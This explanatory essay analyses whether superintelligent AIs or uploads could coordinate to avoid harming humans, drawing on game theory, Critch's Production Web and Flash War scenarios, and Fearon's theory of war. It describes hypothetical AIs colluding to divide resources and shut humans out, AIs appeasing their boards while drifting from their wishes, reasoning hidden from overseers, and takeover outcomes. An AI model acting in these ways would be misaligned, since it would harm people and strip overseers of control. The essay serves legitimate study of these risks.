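# Whether superintelligent AIs or uploads could coordinate among themselves to avoid outcomes harmful to humans

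## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including negotiation and planning. An upload, also called a whole brain emulation or "em", is a human mind copied into software and run on a computer. If many such minds exist, they may compete for resources, customers or military advantage, and competition among capable agents can lead to an outcome that few or none of them wanted. The question is whether they could foresee such an outcome and agree to avoid it. Some writers expect that minds this capable would find a way, while others think that the obstacles to agreement do not shrink as intelligence grows. Even if the minds did reach an agreement, it might not benefit humans.

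### A race between two AIs

Suppose two superintelligent AIs, A and B, run the research and industry of two rival states. Each could get ahead by skipping the safety tests on the next systems it builds, or by seizing energy and raw materials before the other does. Racing means doing either of these things, and restraint means doing neither. Humans suffer much of the harm from a race but don't get to choose between racing and restraint. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and higher numbers are better.

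| What the AIs do | A | B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A alone races | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B alone races | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore A's best reply whatever B does, and since the game is symmetrical, the same holds for B. Both race and get (2,2,0), although (3,3,3) would have been better for A, B and humans. Neither AI has miscalculated, so being cleverer would not change A's choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma with humans added as a bystander.

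A binding agreement would let the two AIs avoid the race. If neither could break a treaty of restraint, the two rows in which only one AI races would drop out, and each AI would choose between 3 for restraint and 2 for racing. But suppose A and B can also make a binding agreement to shut humans out, dividing the land, energy and computing hardware between themselves and ignoring any claims humans had. This deal gives each AI 5 and humans 0, written (5,5,0). AIs that care only about their own payoffs would prefer it to restraint. Humans would then get 0, the same as in the race, even though the AIs had coordinated successfully.

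The AIs could also care about humans. Suppose each AI adds *w* times the humans' payoff to its own, which treats the payoffs as quantities rather than just a ranking. Mutual restraint then beats the shut-out deal when 3 + 3*w* is more than 5, that is, when *w* is above 2/3. If B restrains, A does better to restrain too once *w* is above 1/2. But if B races, A does better to restrain only when 1 + *w* is more than 2, that is, when *w* is above 1. When *w* is between 2/3 and 1, both AIs like mutual restraint best but may still race because each expects the other to. Moderate concern for humans therefore changes which agreement the AIs would want, but they still need one.

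Racing AIs must solve two problems to reach a working treaty. The bargaining problem is how to choose among several agreements that all parties prefer to no agreement. Several treaties are usually possible: one might give the AIs 3.5 and 2.5, another 2.5 and 3.5. Either treaty gives each AI more than the 2 it gets from racing, but each has a reason to hold out for the one it prefers. The enforcement problem is how to make sure the parties keep the agreement they chose. At (3,3,3), either AI gains a point by racing in secret.

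### Whose AIs, and under what order

An AI's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and an AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed this narrow use of "alignment" in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), where he separated getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out which thing is right. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), he again described an aligned system as one that tries to do what "we" want.

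In a world with several principals, it matters who that "we" refers to. If A is intent aligned with the state it serves, A's column in the table is in effect that state's column, and "humans" means everyone who is not a principal. The race goes on as before. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that aligning AI agents with different actors is not enough to prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge. But alignment does change whom the shut-out deal harms. A deal between two misaligned AIs is against all humans, including their own principals, while one between two aligned AIs lets two governments divide the world at everyone else's expense.

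A multipolar world is one in which several agents hold substantial power and none can dictate to the rest. Its opposite is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom says this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. A singleton need not be one mind, since Bostrom also counts a moral code that enforces itself, if it spreads to everyone and directs behaviour closely enough.

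In that last example, a treaty among AIs is hard to distinguish from a world government. An agreement strong enough to stop every AI from racing, everywhere and permanently, would have much of a singleton's power over racing. It would also face the main objection to singletons, which is that nobody outside could respond if it went bad. Bostrom observes that when one state goes bad, others may overtake it, intervene in it or take in the people who leave.

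### Three kinds of bad outcome

Some outcomes are bad for every party, including the AIs. They result from negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative would, as in the row where both AIs race. Other outcomes, like the shut-out deal, are bad only for humans. In a third kind, at least one powerful party wants the outcome and the others do not. For example, when A races alone, A gets 4, while B and humans get 1 each.

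AIs could in principle agree to prevent any outcome that is bad for all of them, because by definition there is some alternative that each of them prefers. The only obstacles are bargaining and enforcement, so if superintelligence helps AIs overcome these, it also helps them avoid such outcomes.

If one powerful party wants the harmful outcome, whether coordination can prevent it depends on what the others can offer or threaten. If B will respond to racing by racing too, A would get 2 rather than 4 without a treaty, so a treaty worth 3 to A is enough to persuade it. If A is so far ahead that B can't respond effectively, A has no reason to sign. A modest offer also won't persuade an AI that wants the harm for its own sake.

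If an outcome is bad only for humans, the AIs have no reason of their own to prevent it. They will avoid it if some of them care about humans, or if humans still hold something the AIs need or fear. Being better at coordinating does not bring about either condition, and it may well make the outcome more likely.

Existing terms divide these cases slightly differently. Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, "conflict" when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and "collusion" when agents cooperate where people did not want them to. In these terms, the race is a conflict and the shut-out deal is collusion. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses "evolutionary future" for one in which competition drives the world in a direction "that almost no one would have chosen". Any compromise that the dominant actors might have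 agreed to beforehand counts instead as a chosen future, so if A and B are the dominant actors, the shut-out deal is a chosen future. Assadi acknowledges that the concept describes who controls the future, not whether the result is good. An argument that powerful AIs could escape an evolutionary future therefore does not yet show that humans would fare well.

### Where the question comes from

The worry about unchecked competition is older than the worry about competing AIs. *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a paper by the economist Robin Hanson (1998) meant to help the search for extraterrestrial life, models it mathematically as a wave of colonists spreading through space. Their ships, or "seeds", land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. If the colonists vary enough in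 what they value, and the process runs for long enough, the leading edge comes to consist of those who move at the highest average speed they can sustain. Colonies at the front grow enormously but lose so many seeds in transit that, on average, only one of the seeds leaving each oasis survives to found another colony.

This can happen even if no colonist wanted it, because those who preferred to stay and enjoy their oasis are no longer at the front. The result depends on the assumption about property rights, which Hanson defends by arguing that it is hard to police ships travelling at a good fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom listed the colonisation race, along with arms races and undesirable paths of evolution, among the problems that a singleton could solve but a world of many independent powers perhaps could not.

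The version in which both parties are AIs goes back at least to July 2008, when Wei Dai posted *trade or merge?* to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and other far-reaching technologies. Dai (2008) started from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because one side knows things that the other does not. Dai thought two AIs would face the same problems but might avoid them by merging into one AI with a compromise goal, so that a whole society of AIs could become a singleton by consent.

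Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave the pessimistic side its popular name in the essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Moloch, the god to whom people sacrificed their children for victory in war, stands for any competition in which someone can gain an advantage by giving up something of value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the others have to do the same or fail. In the end, everyone has the same relative position as before, but the thing of value is gone. In Alexander's example of rats on a crowded island, the sects that make art lose ground to those that only look for food, until no rat makes art. Alexander called such situations multipolar traps and put little hope in a world of many competing AIs. The essay's remedy is a "Gardener", in effect a singleton with human values.

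Alexander's examples range from a single prisoner's dilemma to the growth of a cancer, and these are different things. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas*, a later commentary, argues that the essay is really about selection acting on a population. The race game above can illustrate the difference. Suppose a large population of AIs meet in random pairs, play the game, and copy themselves in proportion to their payoffs. If a share *p* of them restrain, a restrainer earns 1 + 2*p* on average and a racer earns 2 + 2*p*, so racers earn one point more at every value of *p*. Under the standard equation for such a population, *p* falls towards zero at the rate *p*(1 − *p*) from any starting point below 100 per cent. The average payoff is 2 + *p*, so it falls from 3 towards 2 as restraint dies out.

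Two AIs in one race need only a treaty with each other, but a population under selection needs one that also binds every copy and every newcomer, because a single racer can start a shift toward racing. Uploads would be as exposed to this problem as other AIs, since they are also software that anyone with the hardware can copy. Players who remember past games might prevent this shift by punishing racers. Some writers also hope that agents with good values could copy whatever strategy wins without giving up those values (the strategy-stealing assumption).

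Beren Millidge (2025) attacked the pessimism more directly in a keynote at a workshop on the world after human-level AI. Millidge pointed out that plankton live under about as harsh a competition as nature has, yet no one kind has displaced all the others. Millidge argues that cooperation is itself a strong competitive strategy, and that human kindness and fairness evolved because groups that had them did well. Millidge expects AIs to find cooperation easier than humans do, partly because they might read one another's internal states, but also names conditions for it, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings and some way to stop cheating. This is a fair reply to the claim that competition must destroy everything of value. It is less reassuring for humans, who would fail the condition of roughly equal power almost at once in a world of superintelligences. A society of AIs can also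 cooperate internally and still be indifferent to everyone outside it.

### What could count as evidence

Nobody has observed two superintelligences negotiating, so all the evidence is indirect. Bargaining theory and the theory of programs that read each other's code provide proofs, but these depend on assumptions about what the agents know and can verify. Models of long-run competition, such as Hanson's, also deduce their conclusions from assumptions. Scenarios in which AIs run companies and armies are less rigorous, as are arguments about merged AIs or about copies of one upload acting as a superorganism, a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for it. These scenarios and arguments are useful for showing which assumptions would have to hold for the outcomes they describe. Legal arguments concern whether rules that AIs made for their own protection would also cover humans.

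History includes real races and treaties, but they were between parties of about equal intelligence who mostly needed each other's labour or trade. Experiments with current AI agents do involve AIs, but weaker ones than the question is about, and in settings the experimenters chose.

Most of this concerns whether agents can reach and keep agreements. Much less of it concerns how much powerful AIs would gain by leaving humans out, which the 5 in the shut-out deal represents. If that number were 2, A and B would have no reason to prefer the shut-out deal to restraint.

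## Scenarios in which AIs run competing companies and states

In Andrew Critch's "Production Web" story, companies hand their work to software, each for good business reasons, until an economy of machines uses up what humans need to live. Critch published it in March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Several alignment researchers replied in the comments, where they mostly debated whether AIs that served their owners well could let this happen.

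### The Production Web

In the story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into "management assistants", programs that analyze a company's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software direct their staff, even in settling conflicts. Companies that adopt it outperform their competitors, which then have to adopt it too. At some companies, it replaces the chief executive.

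The most automated companies close deals fastest and increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, construction, property and utilities join with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form the production web, an economy that can run without outside input. One member develops an engineering assistant that can also improve the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

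Each company now roughly maximises production in its own industry, though its real objective is encoded in a large, opaque network that its makers tuned for good business results. Humans get plenty of cheap goods. Because human-run banks are too slow for them, the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail they relied on. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts offer little help, because antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare and consumers are getting low prices.

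By the time humans agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies no longer need to please anyone. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need but machines don't, dwindle until no human can survive.

### Why changing the cast does not change the ending

Critch also tells the story with its events rearranged, and every version ends in extinction. In one, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to relax their own rules or lose importance.

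Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is "robust" because it recovers when someone interferes with one of the participants, and "agent-agnostic" because it matters little who carries out which step. A group walking to a restaurant is an everyday example. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and the people at the front may change several times on the way. Persuading the whole group not to go can be easier than persuading one member.

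In the Production Web, competition rewards companies that produce faster and eliminates those that don't. If one company's AI is corrected or shut down, another company takes its place and the process continues. Critch therefore thinks that aligning each AI is not enough. Critch recommends giving AIs strong preferences against human marginalisation and extinction, but also reducing competitive pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. A process that doesn't depend on any one participant can also be beneficial. For example, Critch endorses a proposal for competing private regulators, which might protect society regardless of which regulator does the work.

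Critch built the same pressure to produce into every version of the story. The retellings show that the order in which jobs are automated doesn't matter if that pressure is strong enough, but they can't show how strong it would be. One commenter objected that much of the economy in these stories always makes the most efficient change available, whereas real companies can stay inefficient for years and customers can rebel. A scenario can establish that an outcome is possible under certain assumptions and give critics specific steps to dispute, but it can't establish how likely the outcome is. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told.

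The fastest version is the most relevant to whether AIs could coordinate. In it, the companies are automated organisations that negotiate for themselves and win people over with free houses, food and cars. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid conflict, they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors. They still fortify their borders, but they have solved a bargaining problem, and their treaty closely resembles the shut-out deal in the race between A and B. Humans die in this version even though the AIs can reach agreements.

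### Would an aligned chief executive keep quiet?

Paul Christiano asked at what point in the story an aligned company would act against its own shareholders. In his view, such a company would, like its competitors, automate fully, trade with the web of automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition might force it to keep producing and reinvesting, but it could still choose what to do with the proceeds in the end. If an aligned AI chief executive saw a catastrophe coming, Christiano expected it to explain the situation to the board in the hope that humans would help avoid it. If food or oxygen ran short, AIs working for humans would put as much effort into securing them as into building factories.

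Another commenter added that many AI executives would presumably reason the same way, so each could bring its board a plan for joint restraint and then approach the other companies, many of which would also be looking for a deal.

Critch replied by adding a part of the story that the post had left out. At first, the AI executive meets the board regularly so that the board can correct it. These check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to do without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each board wishes the others would stop dropping check-ins, but they fail to reach an agreement, which Critch attributes partly to antitrust law restricting agreements between competitors. This is the race game again, with boards as the players and check-ins as the restraint they give up.

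Critch considered this executive highly aligned because it follows instructions. Christiano considered it misaligned because it keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants, which is a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. He agreed, however, that an aligned AI is not automatically a good bargainer.

Some of this dispute is about the word "alignment". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it unsafe to round a number close to 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, whereas 1 would remain 1. The calculation fits a company if each of a million decisions preserves 99.99 per cent of the alignment left by the previous one and nobody repairs the loss. Check-ins are a way to repair it, so much depends on whether boards would really abandon them.

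Another commenter pointed out that this depends on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do one within a couple of days, an AI that needs it is only slightly misaligned. If a check-in takes a large share of the effort that went into training the AI, the AI was badly misaligned all along, and Christiano's description is the better one.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, contains a similar trade-off. Two companies let their AIs think in "neuralese", an internal code that is more efficient than written reasoning but harder for humans to read. A third company, Elaris Labs, finds that this makes undesired behaviour harder to catch, and keeps its AI's reasoning readable because it values its reputation for reliability. If customers care about reliability, competition can reward oversight as well as erode it, a possibility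 that Critch's boards never get to test.

### Deals about production and deals about survival

Critch gave a second explanation of how AIs that started out fairly well aligned could fail the people they work for. In it, companies and their AIs bargain successfully over simple objectives, such as production, but not over objectives that are complex, such as safeguarding human values, or that would reduce production. Alignment slips a little each time, and each board accepts this while wishing the other boards would not.

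Critch illustrated how this might start with two imaginary cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that puts business efficiency first develops within A, but the change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet about it. The subculture makes A more productive, and eventually A threatens to dominate B. By then A's leaders have little power to stop the subculture, and B lets a similar one develop to keep up. The two subcultures share a simple goal, so they cooperate well and together overwhelm the cultures they came from.

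Christiano did not see why companies that care only about production would work together. If an American widget company gave its discoveries to Chinese widget companies because they all cared about making widgets, it would lose out to an American company that sold its discoveries. Critch answered that two monopolies might still agree to charge each other lower prices if both gained. But any two self-interested companies could make that deal, including two that worked faithfully for their shareholders, so it gives no special advantage to companies that care only about production.

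The contrast between simple and complex objectives also explains some losses better than others. AIs might well find it hard to write a contract that protects good relationships between parents and children, one of Critch's examples of a human value. But oxygen and drinking water are about as easy to measure as steel. If AIs fail to protect those, it is probably because they would have to give something up and don't care enough about humans to do it. Christiano thought they would have to give up very little.

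### Leaving cooperation to the AIs

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, also thought that the AIs in the Production Web were misaligned in the ordinary sense. Kosoy accepted that AIs aligned with different users might get stuck in an outcome that is bad for all of them, but suggested that humans might not have to solve this problem themselves. The users can ask their AIs to design more cooperative ones. Even an uncooperative AI has an incentive to rewrite itself as a cooperative one if it sees even a small chance that the other AIs will do the same.

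In the race game, even a small chance that the other AI will cooperate could be enough to justify conditional restraint. Suppose an AI can adopt the rule "restrain if the other AI has this rule, and otherwise race", and that AIs can read each other's rules perfectly. If the other AI has the rule with probability *q*, an AI with the rule has an expected payoff of 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. An AI that always races gets 2, because the other AI never restrains against it. The rule is therefore better whenever *q* is above zero.

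Errors weaken this result. If AIs with the rule always recognise each other but mistake a racer for one of their own with probability *e*, they sometimes get 1, while the racers who fool them get 4. The rule is then better only if *q* is above *e*/(1 − *e*). For example, if one racer in ten goes undetected, more than one AI in nine must already have the rule for adopting it to be better. Kosoy's proposal therefore depends on how well AIs can check one another. Kosoy called for more research, but found it plausible that solving alignment would be enough.

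Jesse Clifton, who has worked at the Cooperative AI Foundation, agreed in a separate comment that people can leave much of the thinking about AI cooperation to capable AI assistants. But human overseers will still have to decide how to use those assistants in hard bargaining problems, including what commitments to make. Clifton saw little reason to trust the first powerful AIs and their overseers to think clearly about this unless someone had already done the groundwork. The timing matters because a later, wiser AI may be unable to withdraw a threat that its predecessor made binding.

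### Governments with honest advisers

Carl Shulman, who studies how superhuman AI might change economies and governments, argued that Critch's story leaves out the most powerful actors. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

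Shulman's argument requires only that AIs will not blatantly lie to their own side about a coming extermination, which is a lower bar than perfect alignment. Superintelligent advisers would tell leaders that unregulated AI or a war could kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. They would also help the government spot and suppress any domestic AI company that tried to overthrow it. The great powers would be few enough to bargain with each other, and rich enough to accept a slowdown while staying ahead of everyone else. Shulman thought the great powers' motives would be closer to those that have prevented nuclear war than to the weaker ones behind climate policy.

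Critch's two cultures are in effect a reply to this, because their leaders never notice a single moment at which they ought to act. The reply is less convincing if the advisers are superintelligent, since a good forecaster would presumably warn of gradual extinction as well as sudden extinction. It is more plausible if leaders are as slow to act on gradual dangers as they have been on climate change, even when their advisers are honest.

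Critch also told Shulman there was a 10 per cent or greater chance that two or more cultures would keep making their technology less safe and harder to control until humans went extinct against their will. Critch put the chance of a takeover by a single AI power at about 3 per cent at most. Both figures had fallen significantly over about three years, which Critch attributed to more open discussion among computer scientists and to government pressure on the industry. These estimates are one researcher's judgement from 2021 and don't settle the disagreement with Shulman. Shulman also thought that AIs from several companies or countries might rebel, but blamed misalignment and thought competition would lead people to give such AIs too much freedom. Critch's 10 per cent includes both that case and one in which each AI serves its principal faithfully.

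Shulman wrote that the optimistic argument would fail if AI let tiny companies and countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a later essay, starts from this possibility. In its scenario, more and more people own AIs that obey them and can improve themselves. Any owner can tell an AI to hide, grow stronger in secret and strike first. The essay calls this a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, in which the first attacker probably wins and so escapes punishment. According to the essay, humans could survive this if there were only a handful of AIs, controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely unless the AIs found ways to coordinate that no human has yet thought of. Better alignment would not help, because the danger comes from owners who want to attack, and it would only make their AIs more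 obedient.

### Flash War

In Critch's military story, "Flash War", two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each promises to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. In one version the system retaliates automatically, while in the other human officers watch its output under public orders to retaliate. One country's system malfunctions, and everyone dies. The human officers don't prevent this, because both versions rely on deterring huge threats with huge threats.

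Shulman had said that Critch's scenarios were really hard to bring about without an extreme failure of alignment. Clifton responded with a "Flash War" scenario in which the AIs are mostly aligned. Leaders hand military decisions to AIs, wrongly believing that the AIs are extremely competent at making them. The AIs openly recommend hair-trigger commitments to their leaders in good faith, and persuade them that the plan will not end in catastrophe. When something triggers the commitments, the war moves too fast for anyone to step in. Each side is uncertain how far the other will go, and the AIs fight on until humanity is extinct or civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery.

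A reply to Clifton in the thread argued that leaders would be unlikely to delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. An AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should not be awful at forecasting nuclear war. Bargaining might still break down, but the AI should have told its leaders the odds in advance.

Clifton was less sure, because leaders might see an AI outperform people in many other areas and assume that it was just as good at this one. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge their AIs correctly, it might be only because researchers had built good tests of how AIs behave in a conflict. Leaders who could take back control during a war might also decide that the AI would fight it better.

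This exchange applies more to the AIs that come before superintelligence than to superintelligence. Of Clifton's causes, only uncertainty about the other side's resolve would clearly remain among superintelligent negotiators, and it can lead even well-informed parties to fight.

### What the two sides disagree about

By the end of the thread, Critch had agreed with a summary in which the Production Web depended on failures of both alignment and coordination, so that largely fixing either would make the story implausible. Critch still thought that ignoring human values gives companies and states a real advantage early on, and that many small advantages of this sort could add up before anyone organized a response. Christiano thought the advantage was tiny unless alignment itself turned out to be hard, and Shulman expected honest AIs to raise the alarm while governments could still act. Critch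 therefore wanted an additional researcher to work on bargaining and cooperation, while Christiano thought work on alignment would do more to solve this problem.

Critch's case would hold even if superintelligent AIs were good at making deals, if humans and their early AIs had already failed to coordinate or if the later deals left humans out. Shulman partly agreed about the timing, and thought the more important coordination problems would arise between humans while they were still developing AI.

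Those problems were visible by late 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a law that would let the government block risky training runs and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Like Critch's boards, these companies want everyone to slow down together, but they have gone further and publicly asked for a rule that binds them all. Amodei opposes a general pause, and Shulman has argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a pause would achieve more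 at a later stage and that an early voluntary one could use up the chance for it. Governments have done less. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that the presidential adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", and Bloomberg reported in November that President Trump had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Also in November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

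## Why capable parties can fail to agree

Two AIs about to go to war could instead divide what they would have fought over and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Human states could do the same, yet they still fight. The standard explanation comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) by the political scientist James Fearon. He set aside foolish leaders and leaders who leave their citizens to suffer the harms of war, and asked what could stop two rational states from reaching a deal. Because the theory assumes that both sides reason well, it is a good test of the hope that superintelligent AIs would be too clever to waste resources on conflict.

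### When a deal exists

Suppose A and B, the two AIs from the race, both claim an energy-rich site worth 20 to either of them. They can split it or fight for all of it. If they fight, each side would lose 1, and A would win with probability 0.9. Fighting is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 to A and 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 to B. Any split that gives A between 17 and 19 is better for both than fighting.

Political scientists call this interval the bargaining range. Its width equals the combined cost of the war, here 2. Fearon proved that a range exists whenever fighting is costly, neither side likes gambling for its own sake and the parties can divide the prize finely enough. But the two sides also have to agree on the odds. If B thinks A's chance of winning is only 0.7, B expects 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5 from a war and will concede at most 15. A still wants at least 17, so no deal is acceptable to both.

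With these numbers, a deal is possible only if A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by at most 0.1, which is the two sides' combined losses from war divided by the value of the prize. If war would be more destructive, they can disagree more and still reach a deal. For example, if fighting caused each side losses of 5, A would accept 13 and B would concede up to 19, despite their disagreement about A's chances. Less destructive wars are easier to start by mistake. If AIs fought mostly by hacking, and the winner took over the loser's machines undamaged, a small disagreement could be enough to prevent a deal.

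### Secrets and bluffs

Two fully rational agents with the same evidence should arrive at the same estimate, a principle Fearon takes from the economist John Harsanyi. If two fully rational agents disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, so Fearon's theory has to explain why they don't.

Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.9 if B is weak and 0.7 if B is strong, and only B knows which it is. A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. If A demands 15, B accepts either way. If A demands 19, a weak B accepts, but a strong B fights, and A then gets 0.7 × 20 − 1 = 13 on average. If A thinks the two cases are equally likely, demanding 19 gets it 16 on average, which is more than the certain 15. A therefore runs a 50 per cent risk of war without making any mistake.

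A strong B would like to warn A. But a weak B would give the same warning, since it would gain 4 if A believed it. A therefore has no reason to believe the warning. B could try to prove its strength by doing something that a weak B wouldn't dare to do. States mobilise troops for this purpose, but as Fearon points out, such a signal is often convincing because it creates a risk of war.

Some secrets also lose their value when their owner reveals them. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its army. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced this, and revealing how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

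The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general limit of this kind in 1983. They considered a buyer and a seller who each privately know how much an item is worth to them, when it is uncertain who values it more. Both are self-interested, either may walk away, and no outsider subsidises the deal. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a trade whenever both would benefit, because the buyer or seller could then gain by lying about their value. In the textbook case, both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Even the best procedure produces a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, and about 16 per cent of the possible gains are lost.

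Being smarter doesn't get around this theorem, because it already assumes that both parties calculate perfectly. The theorem doesn't apply if they can make their private facts checkable, or if they know in advance that some deal is good for both. For example, if A and B agree that A would win with probability 0.9, they know that a split of 18 to 2 beats war for both, even if neither knows how much the other would lose by fighting. One of them might still gamble on demanding more, but both would know of a safe demand.

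### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's next cause, the inability to commit, can lead to war even when neither side has secrets. It is easiest to see in a dispute over something indivisible, the last of his three causes. If the energy site works only as a whole, A or B could still give it up in exchange for something else, or they could draw lots for it, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Fearon therefore thought few disputes are truly indivisible.

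Drawing lots works only if the loser accepts the result. Wei Dai gives an example in which the loser wouldn't. Both sides know that A would win a war with probability 0.9, so they could agree to roll a ten-sided die with the same odds and avoid the losses of fighting. But nobody can enforce the agreement. If A lost the roll, it would attack anyway and still have a 0.9 chance of winning. The lottery would therefore raise B's chance of defeat from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. With the payoffs above, the lottery is worth only 0.1 to B, while going to war at once is worth 1, so B refuses to roll. Dai also considered letting B surrender in return for compensation for its lost chance of winning, but once A had taken over, it could seize the compensation too.

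By contrast, a split that gives A 18 needs no enforcement while the odds stay the same, because A would expect only 17 from attacking. The lottery fails because it can leave A with nothing, and A would then do better by attacking. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, concluded from cases like this that indivisibility is not really a separate cause of war. Both sides prefer a lottery to fighting, but they have no way to commit themselves to its result.

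Even a split that benefits both sides can fail if their odds of winning a war are about to change. Suppose the site yields 20 this year and 20 next year, and whoever wins a war gets both years' yield. A would win with probability 0.3 this year but 0.9 next year. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 40 − 1 = 27. If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole 20 this year, and next year A will demand 19 and leave B with 1. B would get at most 21 by waiting, so it attacks. Both would do better if B got 14 each year and A got 6, but A can't promise to settle for 6 once it is strong enough to get 19. As Fearon observes of such cases, B attacks because of the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects A to attack.

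Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power cause agreements to fail, which could be a serious problem for AIs. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in sudden jumps, especially if AIs improve themselves. Goldstein is writing about wars between AIs and humans, but two AIs would face the same difficulty if either might soon make a breakthrough. Concessions can also shift power. If one AI hands over computing hardware to keep the peace, the other may use it to become stronger and ask for more.

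Striking first can shift the odds even faster. Suppose A would win with probability 0.95 if it struck first, but only 0.8 if B did. A then needs at least 18 to refrain from attacking, while B will concede at most 17, so no split is stable, even though both sides prefer many splits to war. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel but dare not turn their backs. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help them, because whoever is killed can't retaliate. Fearon doubted that states are often in so bad a position, and thought that first-strike advantages usually just narrow the bargaining range. AIs may have stronger reasons to hurry, since an AI that has found a flaw in its rival's software loses its advantage once the rival fixes it.

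### What superintelligence could change

Superintelligent AIs would probably forecast wars better than human generals do. They could also prove some claims about their secrets with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. B might prove that it has a program that can break through a certain defence, without showing how the program works. Something similar would have been useful to Japan in 1904. In the example with a strong or weak B, such proofs would prevent war. A strong B would prove its strength, and A would demand 15. If B offered no proof, A would infer that it was weak and demand 19, which a weak B would accept.

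AIs might also be able to verify one another's intentions by inspecting code or internal states. Assadi suggests that advanced lie detection, if possible, could help even humans coordinate. An AI could reveal more than a human, because all of its reasoning runs on hardware that others could in principle examine.

Each of these tools has limits. A proof about a program doesn't show that B will use that program in a war, or that B has no other weapons. Proving that one has a weapon is generally easier than proving that one has no others, so zero-knowledge proofs would be more useful for deterring an attack than for checking that everyone has disarmed. Even excellent forecasters can disagree if they start from different assumptions, and the first war between superintelligences would have no precedents to show which forecast was right. Goldstein adds that AIs and humans may analyse the same data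 in very different ways, which could also be true of two AIs with different designs.

Better information can make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 because it had grown more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy, not because it was unsure what Hitler wanted. Civil wars often continue for years after both sides have learned a great deal about each other, which would be hard to explain if ignorance were the only obstacle to a settlement.

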